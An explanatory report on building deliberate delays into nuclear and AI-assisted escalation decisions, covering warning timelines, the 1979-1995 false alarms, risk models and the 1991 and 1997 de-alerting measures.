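# Building deliberate delay into AI-assisted escalation decisions

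## How a warning becomes a decision, and where delay can be added

An escalation decision is a choice to move a crisis or conflict to a more dangerous level, such as by launching missiles, boarding a ship or striking back at a suspected hacker. Some of these choices leave very little time to think, and people have argued for decades over whether governments should deliberately add more. An engineered delay is a pause that designers or officials build into equipment, software, procedure or policy so that nobody can act the moment action looks necessary. Much of the argument concerns nuclear weapons, but it now extends to AI-assisted decisions, in which a person still makes the choice, using information or advice that an AI system has produced or filtered.

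The United States and Russia both keep nuclear missiles ready to fire within minutes. In the United States, only the president can order their use, and doing so requires no one else's agreement. The people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings up to the president and orders back down are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) lists five functions of NC3: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. A missile warning involves the last three.

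### From heat plume to launch

American infrared satellites detect the heat from a large rocket engine almost at once. Knight-Boyle (2025) describes the next steps in *All the King's Weapons*. Ground stations process the satellite data and send it to three places: NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, which would write and send any launch order. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way.

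So far the evidence comes from one kind of sensor. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts provide a second kind of evidence, but their range is about 3,000 miles, so they would detect an intercontinental missile only about ten minutes after launch. The military calls using both "dual phenomenology", meaning two independent sources that work on different physical principles. A solar reflection can look like a rocket plume in satellite data but leaves no radar track. The radar check is a confirmation step, a check that a person or a second source of evidence must supply before an action goes ahead, and it already takes minutes.

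Crews also check whether anyone had announced a test, but countries do not always give adequate notice. As of May 2026, the United States had not secured an agreement among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to notify one another of launches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China reportedly gave Washington little notice of a submarine missile test that July.

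Officers confer while the sensors work. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, described three conference calls of increasing seriousness. Duty officers could convene a "missile display conference" on any odd signal, and did so many times a year. If the ground stations confirmed the signal, NORAD's commander called a "threat assessment conference", which brought in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and began protective steps such as readying bombers for takeoff. Only a high-confidence assessment led to a "missile attack conference" with the president, and nobody had called one when Marsh wrote. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described a similar bottom-up process to Knight-Boyle in 2025. In a massive surprise attack, however, officers would likely bring the president in immediately, skipping the earlier calls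 in the case where a mistake would be worst.

The president hears a short briefing and can pick from a book of prepared strikes, ask for a new one if time allows, or wait. After an identity check, the command center turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Crews of land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after receiving it, and submarines need about fifteen minutes. Hesitation by individual land-based crews adds almost no delay, because two of the five crews in a squadron are enough to launch its fifty missiles. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

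### How many minutes are left

A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer on launch authority. Marsh calculated how that time would be used, assuming a 12-minute flight for the submarine missile. The calculation is based on radar and command arrangements from 1985, but it still illustrates the time pressure.

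| Step | Land-based missile (minutes) | Submarine missile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection and first reports | 2 | 2 |
| Computer evaluation of the launch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait for a second type of sensor | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| NORAD commander's assessment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left for the president | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
| Sending the order and launching | 3 | 3 |

If the radar is slow to pick up the submarine missile, only two minutes remain before impact, which is less than the launch itself takes. Marsh also calculated the times assuming that launching takes six minutes. The president would then have 14 to 18 minutes to decide against a land-based missile and none against one from a submarine.

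Those figures are generous, because they allow no time for finding the president or explaining the options. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, from about 2016, allows up to three minutes for detection, three or four for assessment (crews in two past false alarms reportedly took eight) and one for the briefing. After the president decides, Minuteman missiles take about seven minutes to reach high altitude, according to a 1975 report from the RAND research institute, excerpted by the National Security Archive (2019). Subtracting all that from thirty minutes leaves roughly fifteen, and senior commanders must still confer and get the president on a secure line in that time. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that twelve minutes remain at most, "and likely much less". Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say under ten. Lewis, in *Is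 Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three.

The estimates seem to differ more because of what each author subtracts than because of any dispute about physics. A decision window is the time between a credible warning and the last moment when a given response is still possible, so its length depends on the response. All these estimates are for firing American land-based missiles before Russian warheads reach them.

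### Launching on warning, or waiting for the blow

Launch on warning means firing after detecting an attack but before its warheads arrive. The US government prefers the term "launch under attack" and says that such a launch would rest on several independent sensors and on the international situation. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls this misleading because nobody can be certain of a nuclear attack until something explodes. The criticism seems fair about certainty, although a radar track of hundreds of warheads is much better evidence than a single satellite alarm. However, Knight-Boyle notes that a president under this pressure could order a launch before any ground radar data arrives.

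The practice entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan because missile silos are vulnerable, since they do not move and an enemy knows where they are. A second fear is that the president could die before acting. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out that getting a usable decision from a successor would then be very difficult.

The alternative is to absorb the attack and then respond. Submarines at sea would probably survive, as would any bombers that had left their bases, and retaliation that depends on them has no thirty-minute deadline. Defenders of prompt launch argue that the fast option does no harm because the president can already choose to wait. Critics reply that an option with a deadline changes how everyone behaves before the deadline. General Lee Butler, who commanded the bombers and land-based missiles in the early 1990s, said that planners had built a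 process that "powerfully biased" the president toward launching before the first warhead arrived. Butler's testimony carries weight because the critics' claim is about how the procedure affects the people inside it, and the president's formal right to wait does not answer that claim.

### The two errors

Any delay makes a leader less likely to act on a false warning but more likely to act too late on a true one. Marsh set out these errors in a two-by-two table, based on whether there is an attack and whether the leader orders a counterstrike, and argued that lowering the chance of one error necessarily raises the chance of the other. That holds as long as the evidence and the forces stay the same. Better sensors can make both errors less likely, and forces that survive an attack make a late response less harmful.

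A little algebra shows what the argument turns on. Let p be the probability that a warning is true. Suppose a delay cuts the chance of acting on a false warning by a, and raises the chance of losing the response to a real attack by b. Let F be the harm from a mistaken launch and L the harm from a lost response. The delay is worth having when

(1 − p) × a × F > p × b × L.

Nobody has trustworthy numbers for these terms, but each is useful on its own. The size of a depends on what information arrives during the wait. Three extra minutes may settle whether the warning is real, but they gain little beyond calmer nerves if they end just before radar can pick anything up. The product of b and L depends on which weapons would survive an attack, so it is large for a country that relies on silos and small for one with submarines at sea. The formula also treats p as fixed, although one of the main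 objections to slowing weapons down is that it might tempt an enemy to attack.

### Four places to put a delay

Delay can be built into the weapon. Technicians could pin open the safety switches in Minuteman silos, which would electronically block outside launch signals from reaching the missiles until someone reversed the work. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, list this among several forms of de-alerting, which means changing weapons that remain in service so that they take much longer to launch. Because the delay is physical, it holds even if a frightened president orders a launch, but it is also slow to undo when the threat is real.

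Delay can be built into the procedure. According to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower approved a system called "Positive Control" for the bomber force in 1958. Marsh writes that in the 1980s, bombers that took off on warning flew to holding positions and waited for an order to attack or come home. This may be the most attractive kind of delay, because taking off quickly protected the bombers and the irrevocable step came later. Missiles cannot be held between launch and attack in this way.

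Delay can be added to the policy on when to respond. Brown and Lewis, writing around 2013, wanted the president to replace the requirement for a prompt response with plans that assume the forces will wait days or longer before retaliating. This would require no physical changes to the missiles, and some forces would stay on alert. But a president could drop such guidance mid-crisis. In its 2013 guidance, the Obama administration went only part of the way, telling the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it.

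Last, delay can be added to the software that presents a recommendation. For example, a warning display could show an officer the satellite and radar data first, and withhold the computer's recommendation until the officer has entered their own judgment. This delays when the officer sees the recommendation without making the weapons any less ready. Whoever configures the software can presumably switch the pause off.

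### Where AI can enter

AI can enter this chain at four points. The first is sensing. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software might compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a malfunctioning sensor. The second is data fusion, which combines satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one picture. The Pentagon has announced work on this. Today's warning systems are semi-automated, and people still interpret their output.

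The third point is advice, where a system might summarize the situation or rank the options for a commander. As of September 2025, Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. He worries more about AI in neighboring intelligence and conventional systems, whose output could reach a president without anyone mentioning where it came from. The fourth point is the routing and authentication of orders. Congress declared in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities or the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a launch order.

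Time saved at any of these points may or may not go to the president. If software settles in one minute what now takes a crew four, the president might get the other three minutes, or planners might come to expect an answer three minutes sooner. Fusion could also weaken the confirmation step. Satellite and radar are a good check on each other because they fail for different reasons. If both feed one model and the officer sees only its combined result, an error in that model can undo this independence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny or to miss what it did not flag, makes the officer less likely to notice such an error. Shanahan expects this bias to be strongest under time pressure and stress.

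### How a cyber response differs

An intruder may have been inside a network for months before a defender notices. Unlike a missile, a cyberattack has no flight time, and there is usually no moment of impact by which the defender must respond. The exception is fast-spreading malware, which can do most of its damage within minutes or hours. The attacker is also harder to identify. A missile's track leads back to a launch point, but an intrusion may pass through hijacked machines in several countries, so attribution (establishing who carried out the operation) can take weeks.

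Many of the available responses are also reversible. Containment means defending inside one's own network, such as by isolating a machine or blocking an account. If the alarm was false, some people lose some work and an administrator restores the connection. Breaking into the suspected attacker's systems is much harder to undo, and it may hit a hospital or a company whose computers the attacker had hijacked. In a fast intrusion, waiting an hour before striking back usually does little harm, but the defender can lose the network if containment is delayed that long.

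## False alarms from 1979 to 1995 and what a few minutes were worth

Two American and two Russian false alarms offer some evidence on what crews can learn while they wait. The American ones are much better documented, because the government has declassified memoranda that officials wrote within days of the alarms. Outsiders know about the Russian ones largely from interviews and press reports.

### Test data on live screens, 1979

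On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Early press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers somehow crossed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the fault. The same data appeared at the Pentagon's command center and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

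In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979), military assistant to Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, passed on an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for the president. The satellites and radars sent some of their data straight to the command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the 200 missiles. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, the second of the three levels of emergency call, and officers judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

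Six minutes was barely enough. By Marsh's timings for a submarine missile, a president who wanted to fire before impact would have had to give the order by minute nine, or by minute six if the launch went slowly. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that the alarm had neither activated any nuclear-armed aircraft nor raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown wrote within two weeks of the alarm and is probably the better source, though he had an obvious interest in reassuring the president.

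Brown also assured Carter that a new rule on connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but officials had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

### A faulty chip, 1980

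The next serious failure came seven months later, in a different part of the same computer system. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. SAC's screens showed large numbers of missiles while NORAD's own screens showed none. *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, found that NORAD had no way of seeing what it was transmitting.

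The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, includes a timeline of the June 3 alarm. SAC's display first showed two missiles, then quickly jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After six minutes, the display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display began showing 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly landed. A threat assessment conference followed and ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

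That is longer than a land-based missile takes to arrive from Russia. But Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. The decisive evidence was therefore available early, and much of the remaining time went on finding the source of the data and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours.

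Brzezinski may have come much closer to a deadline than this timeline suggests. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball puts it on June 3, 1980, which fits the hour because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Gates was retelling someone else's memory, so the details may be wrong. If the story is roughly right, officers at the command posts already had good reason to dismiss the alarm while Brzezinski, unaware of this, was preparing to wake the president.

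The fault returned on June 6, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find it. Engineers had installed a software check to catch the error, but it failed. SAC crews started their engines again and stood down 17 minutes after the first false display.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in a real sense "the total system worked properly", since people had caught the machines' errors. The GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, argued that the outcome depended partly on luck. He thought officers might have launched the bombers or gone further if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a computer fault, or if relations had been worse. Such a coincidence was plausible, because on March 15, 1980, between the two failures, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles for training,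 and one seemed for a while to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have been showing real missiles.

One of the repairs added a deliberate delay. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to send crews to their aircraft on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. This check shortens the bombers' head start, which matters if submarine missiles really are on the way. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether controllers busy looking for a computer fault could have recognized a real attack that followed it.

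### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command center near Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it to his superiors, who would decide how to respond. He told them it was a false alarm.

Investigators later found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off cloud tops for a launch, as the broadcaster RFE/RL recounts, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. Petrov did not know this at the time. According to Physics Today, he judged the alarm false mainly because an American first strike would have involved a barrage of missiles, and five were far too few. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which was more reliable, would have picked up real missiles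 some minutes later, and it showed nothing.

Petrov had to decide before radar evidence could be conclusive, and he relied on his view of what an attack would look like. Radar then provided an independent check in time, but if he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would have been considering retaliation in the minutes before any evidence could contradict the report. The timing was also bad, because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

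Petrov was first praised for waiting, then reprimanded over paperwork. He believed the incident had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. Anyone designing a confirmation step should probably worry about this, since the step depends on somebody being willing to delay a warning and answer for it afterwards.

### A research rocket, 1995

Petrov's reasoning works less well for a single missile, because an attack might open with one. Russian planners had long feared that an American submarine would explode a warhead high above Russia to blind its radars before the main strike.

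On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Moscow weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. Officers activated his nuclear briefcase, and he conferred with military leaders. In the usual account, they established after about eight minutes that the rocket was heading out to sea and away from Russia, a few minutes before the deadline for a response. It came down near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

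Some see this as a near-disaster because a routine scientific launch, announced in advance and at a time of good relations, set off a process designed for nuclear war and used up most of the decision window. The alarm helped prompt plans to take missiles off alert. Others argue that the system worked as intended. The radar had detected a real rocket, crews reported it to their superiors, and further tracking showed where it was going. No other missiles appeared, and there is no good evidence that anyone wanted to fire. Some analysts also suspect that Yeltsin, who told reporters about the briefcase the next day, had political reasons to play up the episode.

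The second reading seems more convincing about what Russian leaders were likely to do that morning, though the first is a fair warning about slightly different circumstances. The rocket's trajectory settled the matter. A second type of sensor would not have, because the rocket was real and a satellite in the right place would have confirmed the launch. If a rocket had flown a more threatening path during a crisis, it would have looked worse with every minute of tracking.

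### Putting numbers on false alarms

Alarms this serious were rare. NORAD records from 1977 to 1983 show six threat assessment conferences, all between 1978 and 1980, compared with 43 to 255 lesser conferences a year about possible threats. Most of the six were probably less frightening than the two computer failures. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described one that lasted seven minutes. It was triggered by a radar near the end of the warning sequence, so an attack was unlikely from the start.

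Marsh used these records to compare two launch rules. The first lets a president launch on evidence from one type of sensor. With roughly one serious false alarm a year, that rule could lead to a mistaken launch about once a year. The second requires satellites and radars to agree, so two separate false alarms would have to overlap for long enough to launch. Marsh set the required overlap at three minutes of a 30-minute missile flight, so the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance is 27/525,600, or about 0.00005, and the expected wait for such an overlap is over 19,000 years.

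The large gap between the rules is the best argument for waiting for the second sensor. But the 19,000-year figure holds only if the alarms are independent, and neither American computer failure began in a sensor. A fault between the sensors and the screen could imitate detections by both types at once. In 1979 and 1980 officers were protected from this because they could also check the raw sensor displays.

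Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a broader model covering both the United States and Russia. At its simplest, the yearly rate of mistaken launches along any one path is

alarms per year × chance that an alarm stays unresolved × chance that leaders respond by launching.

The model adds up several such paths. Only a serious alarm can reach the leaders in calm times, but in a crisis a minor one can too if nobody resolves it before the decision window closes. A nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a missile strike is another path but adds little to the total. The model assumes that alarms arrive at random, at the rates NORAD recorded from 1977 to 1983, and that a crisis most likely occurs once in fifty years and lasts 13 to 30 days.

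The time it takes to resolve a minor alarm follows an exponential distribution. If the average is y minutes and leaders have w minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y).

The last term is the hardest to estimate, because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first, then update on the alarms that passed without a launch. After n such alarms, the average chance that the next one leads to a launch is 1/(n + 2), so ten would still leave a chance of one in twelve. This cautious treatment of a short record may push the estimates up, but the model also leaves out many ways things could go wrong.

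The median estimate is a 0.9% chance of a mistaken launch per year, and the mean is 2%. The 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%. The absence of a nuclear war does little to narrow these estimates. The chance of forty years without a mistaken launch would be about 45% at a yearly risk of 2%, but only about 5% at a yearly risk of 7%, so the top of the range looks doubtful.

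Barrett and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first moves missile submarines so far from the other country's coast that their missiles take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The second secretly lowers a country's alert level half of the time, so that an enemy never knows when to strike.

| Policy | Median yearly chance, if launch is possible in calm or crisis | Median yearly chance, if launch is possible only in a crisis |
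|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both lower alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Given the uncertainty, the comparison between rows is more informative than the percentages themselves. The result for lowered alert follows almost directly from the assumption that no false alarm during a lowered period can lead to a launch. If both countries are safe half the time, the risk falls by about half. Moving the submarines reduces the risk more because it lengthens the decision window, and in this model the share of unresolved minor alarms shrinks exponentially with time. However, the other country would have to believe that the submarines had moved.

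### When extra minutes stop helping

The value of extra time depends heavily on that exponential assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that crews take four minutes on average to resolve a false alarm. Then e^(−8/4), or 13.5%, of false alarms remain unresolved after eight minutes, and only 1.8% after 16. The second eight minutes resolve nearly seven-eighths of the false alarms that were left, and each further eight minutes would resolve the same share of the remainder.

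Now suppose waiting cannot resolve 2% of false alarms, because no evidence to expose them will arrive before the deadline. The unresolved share becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × e^(−w/4).

| Minutes available | Unresolved if time can settle every alarm | Unresolved if time cannot settle 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.5% | 15.3% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 24 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 32 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

The first extra eight minutes are still well worth having. At 150 minor alarms a year, crews would face about nine in a three-week crisis. An eight-minute window would leave more than one unresolved on average, and a 16-minute window about a third of one. Extending the window from 24 minutes to 32 achieves almost nothing, and even longer windows don't get below 2%.

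The value of a delay therefore depends on the evidence that arrives during it. Planners would do better to base its length on when the next radar will have a view, or when someone can reach the country that launched the rocket, than on a round number of minutes. The unresolved 2% might include a real rocket on an ambiguous path, a fault that sends the same false data to every screen, or an AI classifier that repeats its mistake on each new image. In these cases, a second source that fails for different reasons is more useful than extra time with the first.

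An alarm on October 3, 1979, is a partial exception. A West Coast radar reported, with high confidence, a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom, who was on the emergency call, described it in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) as "a very chilling experience". No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact passed, and the duty officer decided not to bring in Brown and Brzezinski. Two days later, Odom's *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) reported that the cause was still unknown and that a falling Soviet space object looked less likely than before, but Hart and Goldwater later blamed a falling rocket body. The officers could dismiss the alarm without knowing its cause because nothing had landed.

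Waiting until the predicted moment of impact would expose almost any false alarm about an attack on a country's own territory. But waiting is reasonable only if enough of the country's weapons, leaders and communications would survive a real attack. After the June 1980 alarms, Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged Brzezinski to fund that kind of survivability. He wanted the president to be able to absorb a very large attack and respond "at a time of our choosing, not in the five or ten minutes" that NORAD could provide.

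## The 1991 stand-down and the 1997 plan to take missiles off alert

The repairs made after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 changed the warning system but left the weapons as ready to launch as before. The first big effort to make the weapons slower to launch came in the fall of 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow. It took only days to carry out, and most of the missiles involved were already due to be scrapped.

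### What stood down in 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that all American strategic bombers would leave alert immediately. The land-based missiles due for elimination under START, the arms treaty he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had signed that July, would leave alert too. In the same speech, he withdrew short-range nuclear weapons from ships and ground forces (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). Defense Secretary Dick Cheney signed the bomber order the next day. Some bombers had stood fueled and armed, with crews close by, since 1957. According to a study on the National Security Archive's website, the order left none on alert for the first time in over thirty years.

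The missiles were 450 Minuteman IIs. Crews went down into each silo and turned a key to open its safety switch. The work took two days or less, according to an official history cited in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015). The Navy then went further than the speech had. On October 1 it ended the alert patrols of ten older submarines, which carried 1,600 warheads on Poseidon missiles, Stars and Stripes reported in *Poseidons halt Soviet coast patrol* (1991). The U.S. Naval Institute (1991) counted eleven submarines.

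Gorbachev replied about a week after Bush's speech. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) lists his main steps. He ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines deactivated, promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness, and confined rail-based missiles to their garrisons. The two governments had not negotiated any of this beforehand.

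Critics of de-alerting doubt that 1991 is much of a precedent. *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish 1998), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, uses "deactivation" to mean taking a weapon off alert early when the government is going to scrap it. Nobody needs to be able to return such a weapon to alert, so removing it is little evidence of whether a country can safely slow down the weapons it relies on. The Minuteman IIs fit this description because the Pentagon had decided to retire them all rather than pay for upgrades, according to the National Park Service, which preserves a former Minuteman site. The Poseidon submarines were also leaving the fleet.

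The bombers stayed in service and could "return to alert status if needed", according to a Pentagon briefing from the time that is also in the National Security Archive's collection. They were a real test of de-alerting, but an easy one, because newer missiles in silos and submarines remained on alert and an enemy would have gained little by catching the bombers on the ground. Bombers also needed slowing the least, since commanders could call them back after takeoff. Still, the order removed one common reaction to a false alarm. Bomber crews had started their engines twice within four days in June 1980, but after September 1991 no armed bombers were kept ready for them.

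NATO later also relaxed the nuclear readiness of its fighter-bombers in Europe, from minutes to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002. The bombs stayed in vaults a few meters below the aircraft. Kristensen and McKinzie (2012), who recount this in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, point out that none of the slowdowns since 1991 proved destabilizing. That is reassuring about peacetime, but critics expect trouble in a crisis, when somebody tries to put the weapons back on alert.

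Many nuclear weapons stayed on alert throughout. In March 1998 the head of Strategic Command said the United States had "a little over 2,300" on alert, more than a third of its strategic warheads.

### Aiming at the ocean

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Missiles on alert would instead point at the open ocean in normal times. Britain made the same arrangement with Russia a month later, and France and China later made their own pledges.

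The agreement left the missiles as ready to fire as before. Commanders could load the old targets back into the guidance computers within seconds, according to Blair and colleagues, or within minutes, according to Kristensen and McKinzie. Either is too short to discover that a warning is false. The change appealed to Strategic Command partly because it was easy to reverse, and the command judged that it had "no deterrent or war fighting impact".

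Detargeting has one modest benefit. If an American missile launched purely because of a malfunction, it would land in the sea. A Russian missile might not, because without a programmed target it would automatically switch back to its wartime target. Detargeting does not protect against a leader who deliberately launches on a false warning, since crews would load the real targets as part of carrying out the order.

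Each country also had no way to tell whether the other had kept its word, because the change was only to data in a computer's memory. In *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair later proposed a stronger version that would take many hours to reverse, but he rated even that low on verifiability.

### The 1997 plan

Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution analyst who had been a missile launch officer, published the plan with Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel in Scientific American in November 1997. They worried mainly about Russia. Only a third of its modern early-warning radars worked. It usually had two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, and most of its truck-mounted missiles sat in garages. Western submarines cruised about 2,000 miles from Moscow, so Russian procedures allowed less than 15 minutes to detect an attack, decide what to do and send the order. The Russian General Staff evidently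 feared that if it waited any longer, only tens of missiles would survive to respond.

The 1997 plan had the United States move first, by removing the weapons that most threatened Russian silos or making them slower to launch. Russian leaders who no longer expected to lose their missiles in a sudden strike could wait out an alarm. Delays on American weapons would in effect give those leaders more time to decide, which Washington could not do by improving its own warning system.

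The American president would give six orders:

- Take the warheads off all 50 MX missiles, which carried ten each.
- Pin open the safety switches of the roughly 500 Minuteman IIIs, and immobilize those missiles more thoroughly if Russia did the same.
- Unload the eight Trident submarines due for retirement, and halve the warheads on each missile in the others.
- Replace the most powerful Trident warheads with weaker ones.
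- Let Russian inspectors check all this, using visits that START already allowed.
- Keep submarines at sea at least 24 hours from being able to launch, and mostly out of range of Russia.

In reply, the Russian president would unload 46 missiles and 15 submarines, immobilize the other silo missiles due for retirement, put every remaining submarine on 24 hours' notice, and disable the truck launchers so that they took at least a few hours to ready. Blair and colleagues thought most of the work would take a year or two.

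The proposal set out several ways to delay a missile launch. Most of the details below come from the 1997 article. The time for refitting submarine guidance systems comes from Blair's testimony to Congress the following spring (Blair 1998, *Hearings on The Changing Strategic Landscape of Nuclear Policy*), and the times for the safety switches are estimates that the Union of Concerned Scientists collected.

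| Measure | How it works | Time to reverse | Could the other side see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned ignition switches | A launch command cannot ignite the engine until a crew enters the silo and closes the switch | Under 12 hours to about 4 days for the whole American force | Only by visiting silos |
| Immobilized silo lids | Crews remove the device that powers the lid, so only heavy equipment can open it | Not given; probably long, since each silo needs a crane | By inspection, and satellites might spot the cranes |
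| Removed guidance batteries | The missile has no power to steer itself in flight | Not given | Only by inspection |
| Removed warheads | Technicians store the warheads away from the missiles | Weeks | Yes, by satellite and inspection |
| Submarines on modified alert | The crew must first remove flood plates from the launch tubes and complete other steps | About 18 hours | Not while at sea |
| Submarine guidance systems in storage on board | The crew must refit one to each missile | About 3 days for 24 missiles | Not while at sea, but seals would allow a later check |
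| Disabled truck launchers | Changes to the garage or the truck stop the missile from tilting upright to fire | A few hours or more | Probably by inspection |

Eighteen hours was already normal for about half of the American submarines at sea, which were on modified alert while they traveled to their launch stations. The plan would have kept all American submarines at sea at that alert level or lower. Russian crews could not have stored their missiles' guidance systems separately, because they could not reach the missiles from inside the submarine. Russian experts were considering the lid and battery measures because, they said, Russia had nowhere to put so many loose warheads.

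Removing warheads is the easiest of these measures to check, but it also makes checking more important. Blair later warned that if a country stored its warheads in a few depots, an enemy with a handful of hidden weapons could destroy most of them. He preferred to separate the warheads from the missiles but keep both scattered. Half of the 450 Minuteman silos would hold unarmed missiles, and the other half would hold one warhead each. Trident submarines would carry warheads in some tubes and unarmed missiles in others. Re-arming would take days to weeks, and an attacker would still have to hit hundreds of targets.

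Bailey and Barish objected that most of the 1997 proposals amounted to early retirements. The objection is fair for the MX missiles and the eight submarines. Only two of the six American orders, the pinned switches and the 24-hour notice for submarines, put a delay on weapons that would stay in service. However, those two matter most for false alarms because, with the MX unloaded, they covered every American missile that could still have been launched promptly.

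### How long a pinned switch would hold

Pinning the switches is the simplest measure in the plan, and the time it takes to undo depends mostly on how many maintenance crews are available. Blair estimated this for a force of 450 Minuteman IIIs, in figures that the Union of Concerned Scientists quotes. The missiles come in 45 groups of ten, and he assumed two teams per group. Each team needs an hour to prepare and travel, an hour and a half at each silo, and 0.15 hours to drive to the next one. Most of the time at the silo goes on waiting for a security plug in the entry hatch to open, which takes an hour by itself. A team's kth missile is therefore ready after

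1 + 1.5k + 0.15(k − 1) hours.

The first 90 missiles would be back on alert after two and a half hours, and all 450 after about nine. With one team per group, the whole force would take a little over 17 hours. In 1994, Strategic Command estimated that a force of 580 would take four days.

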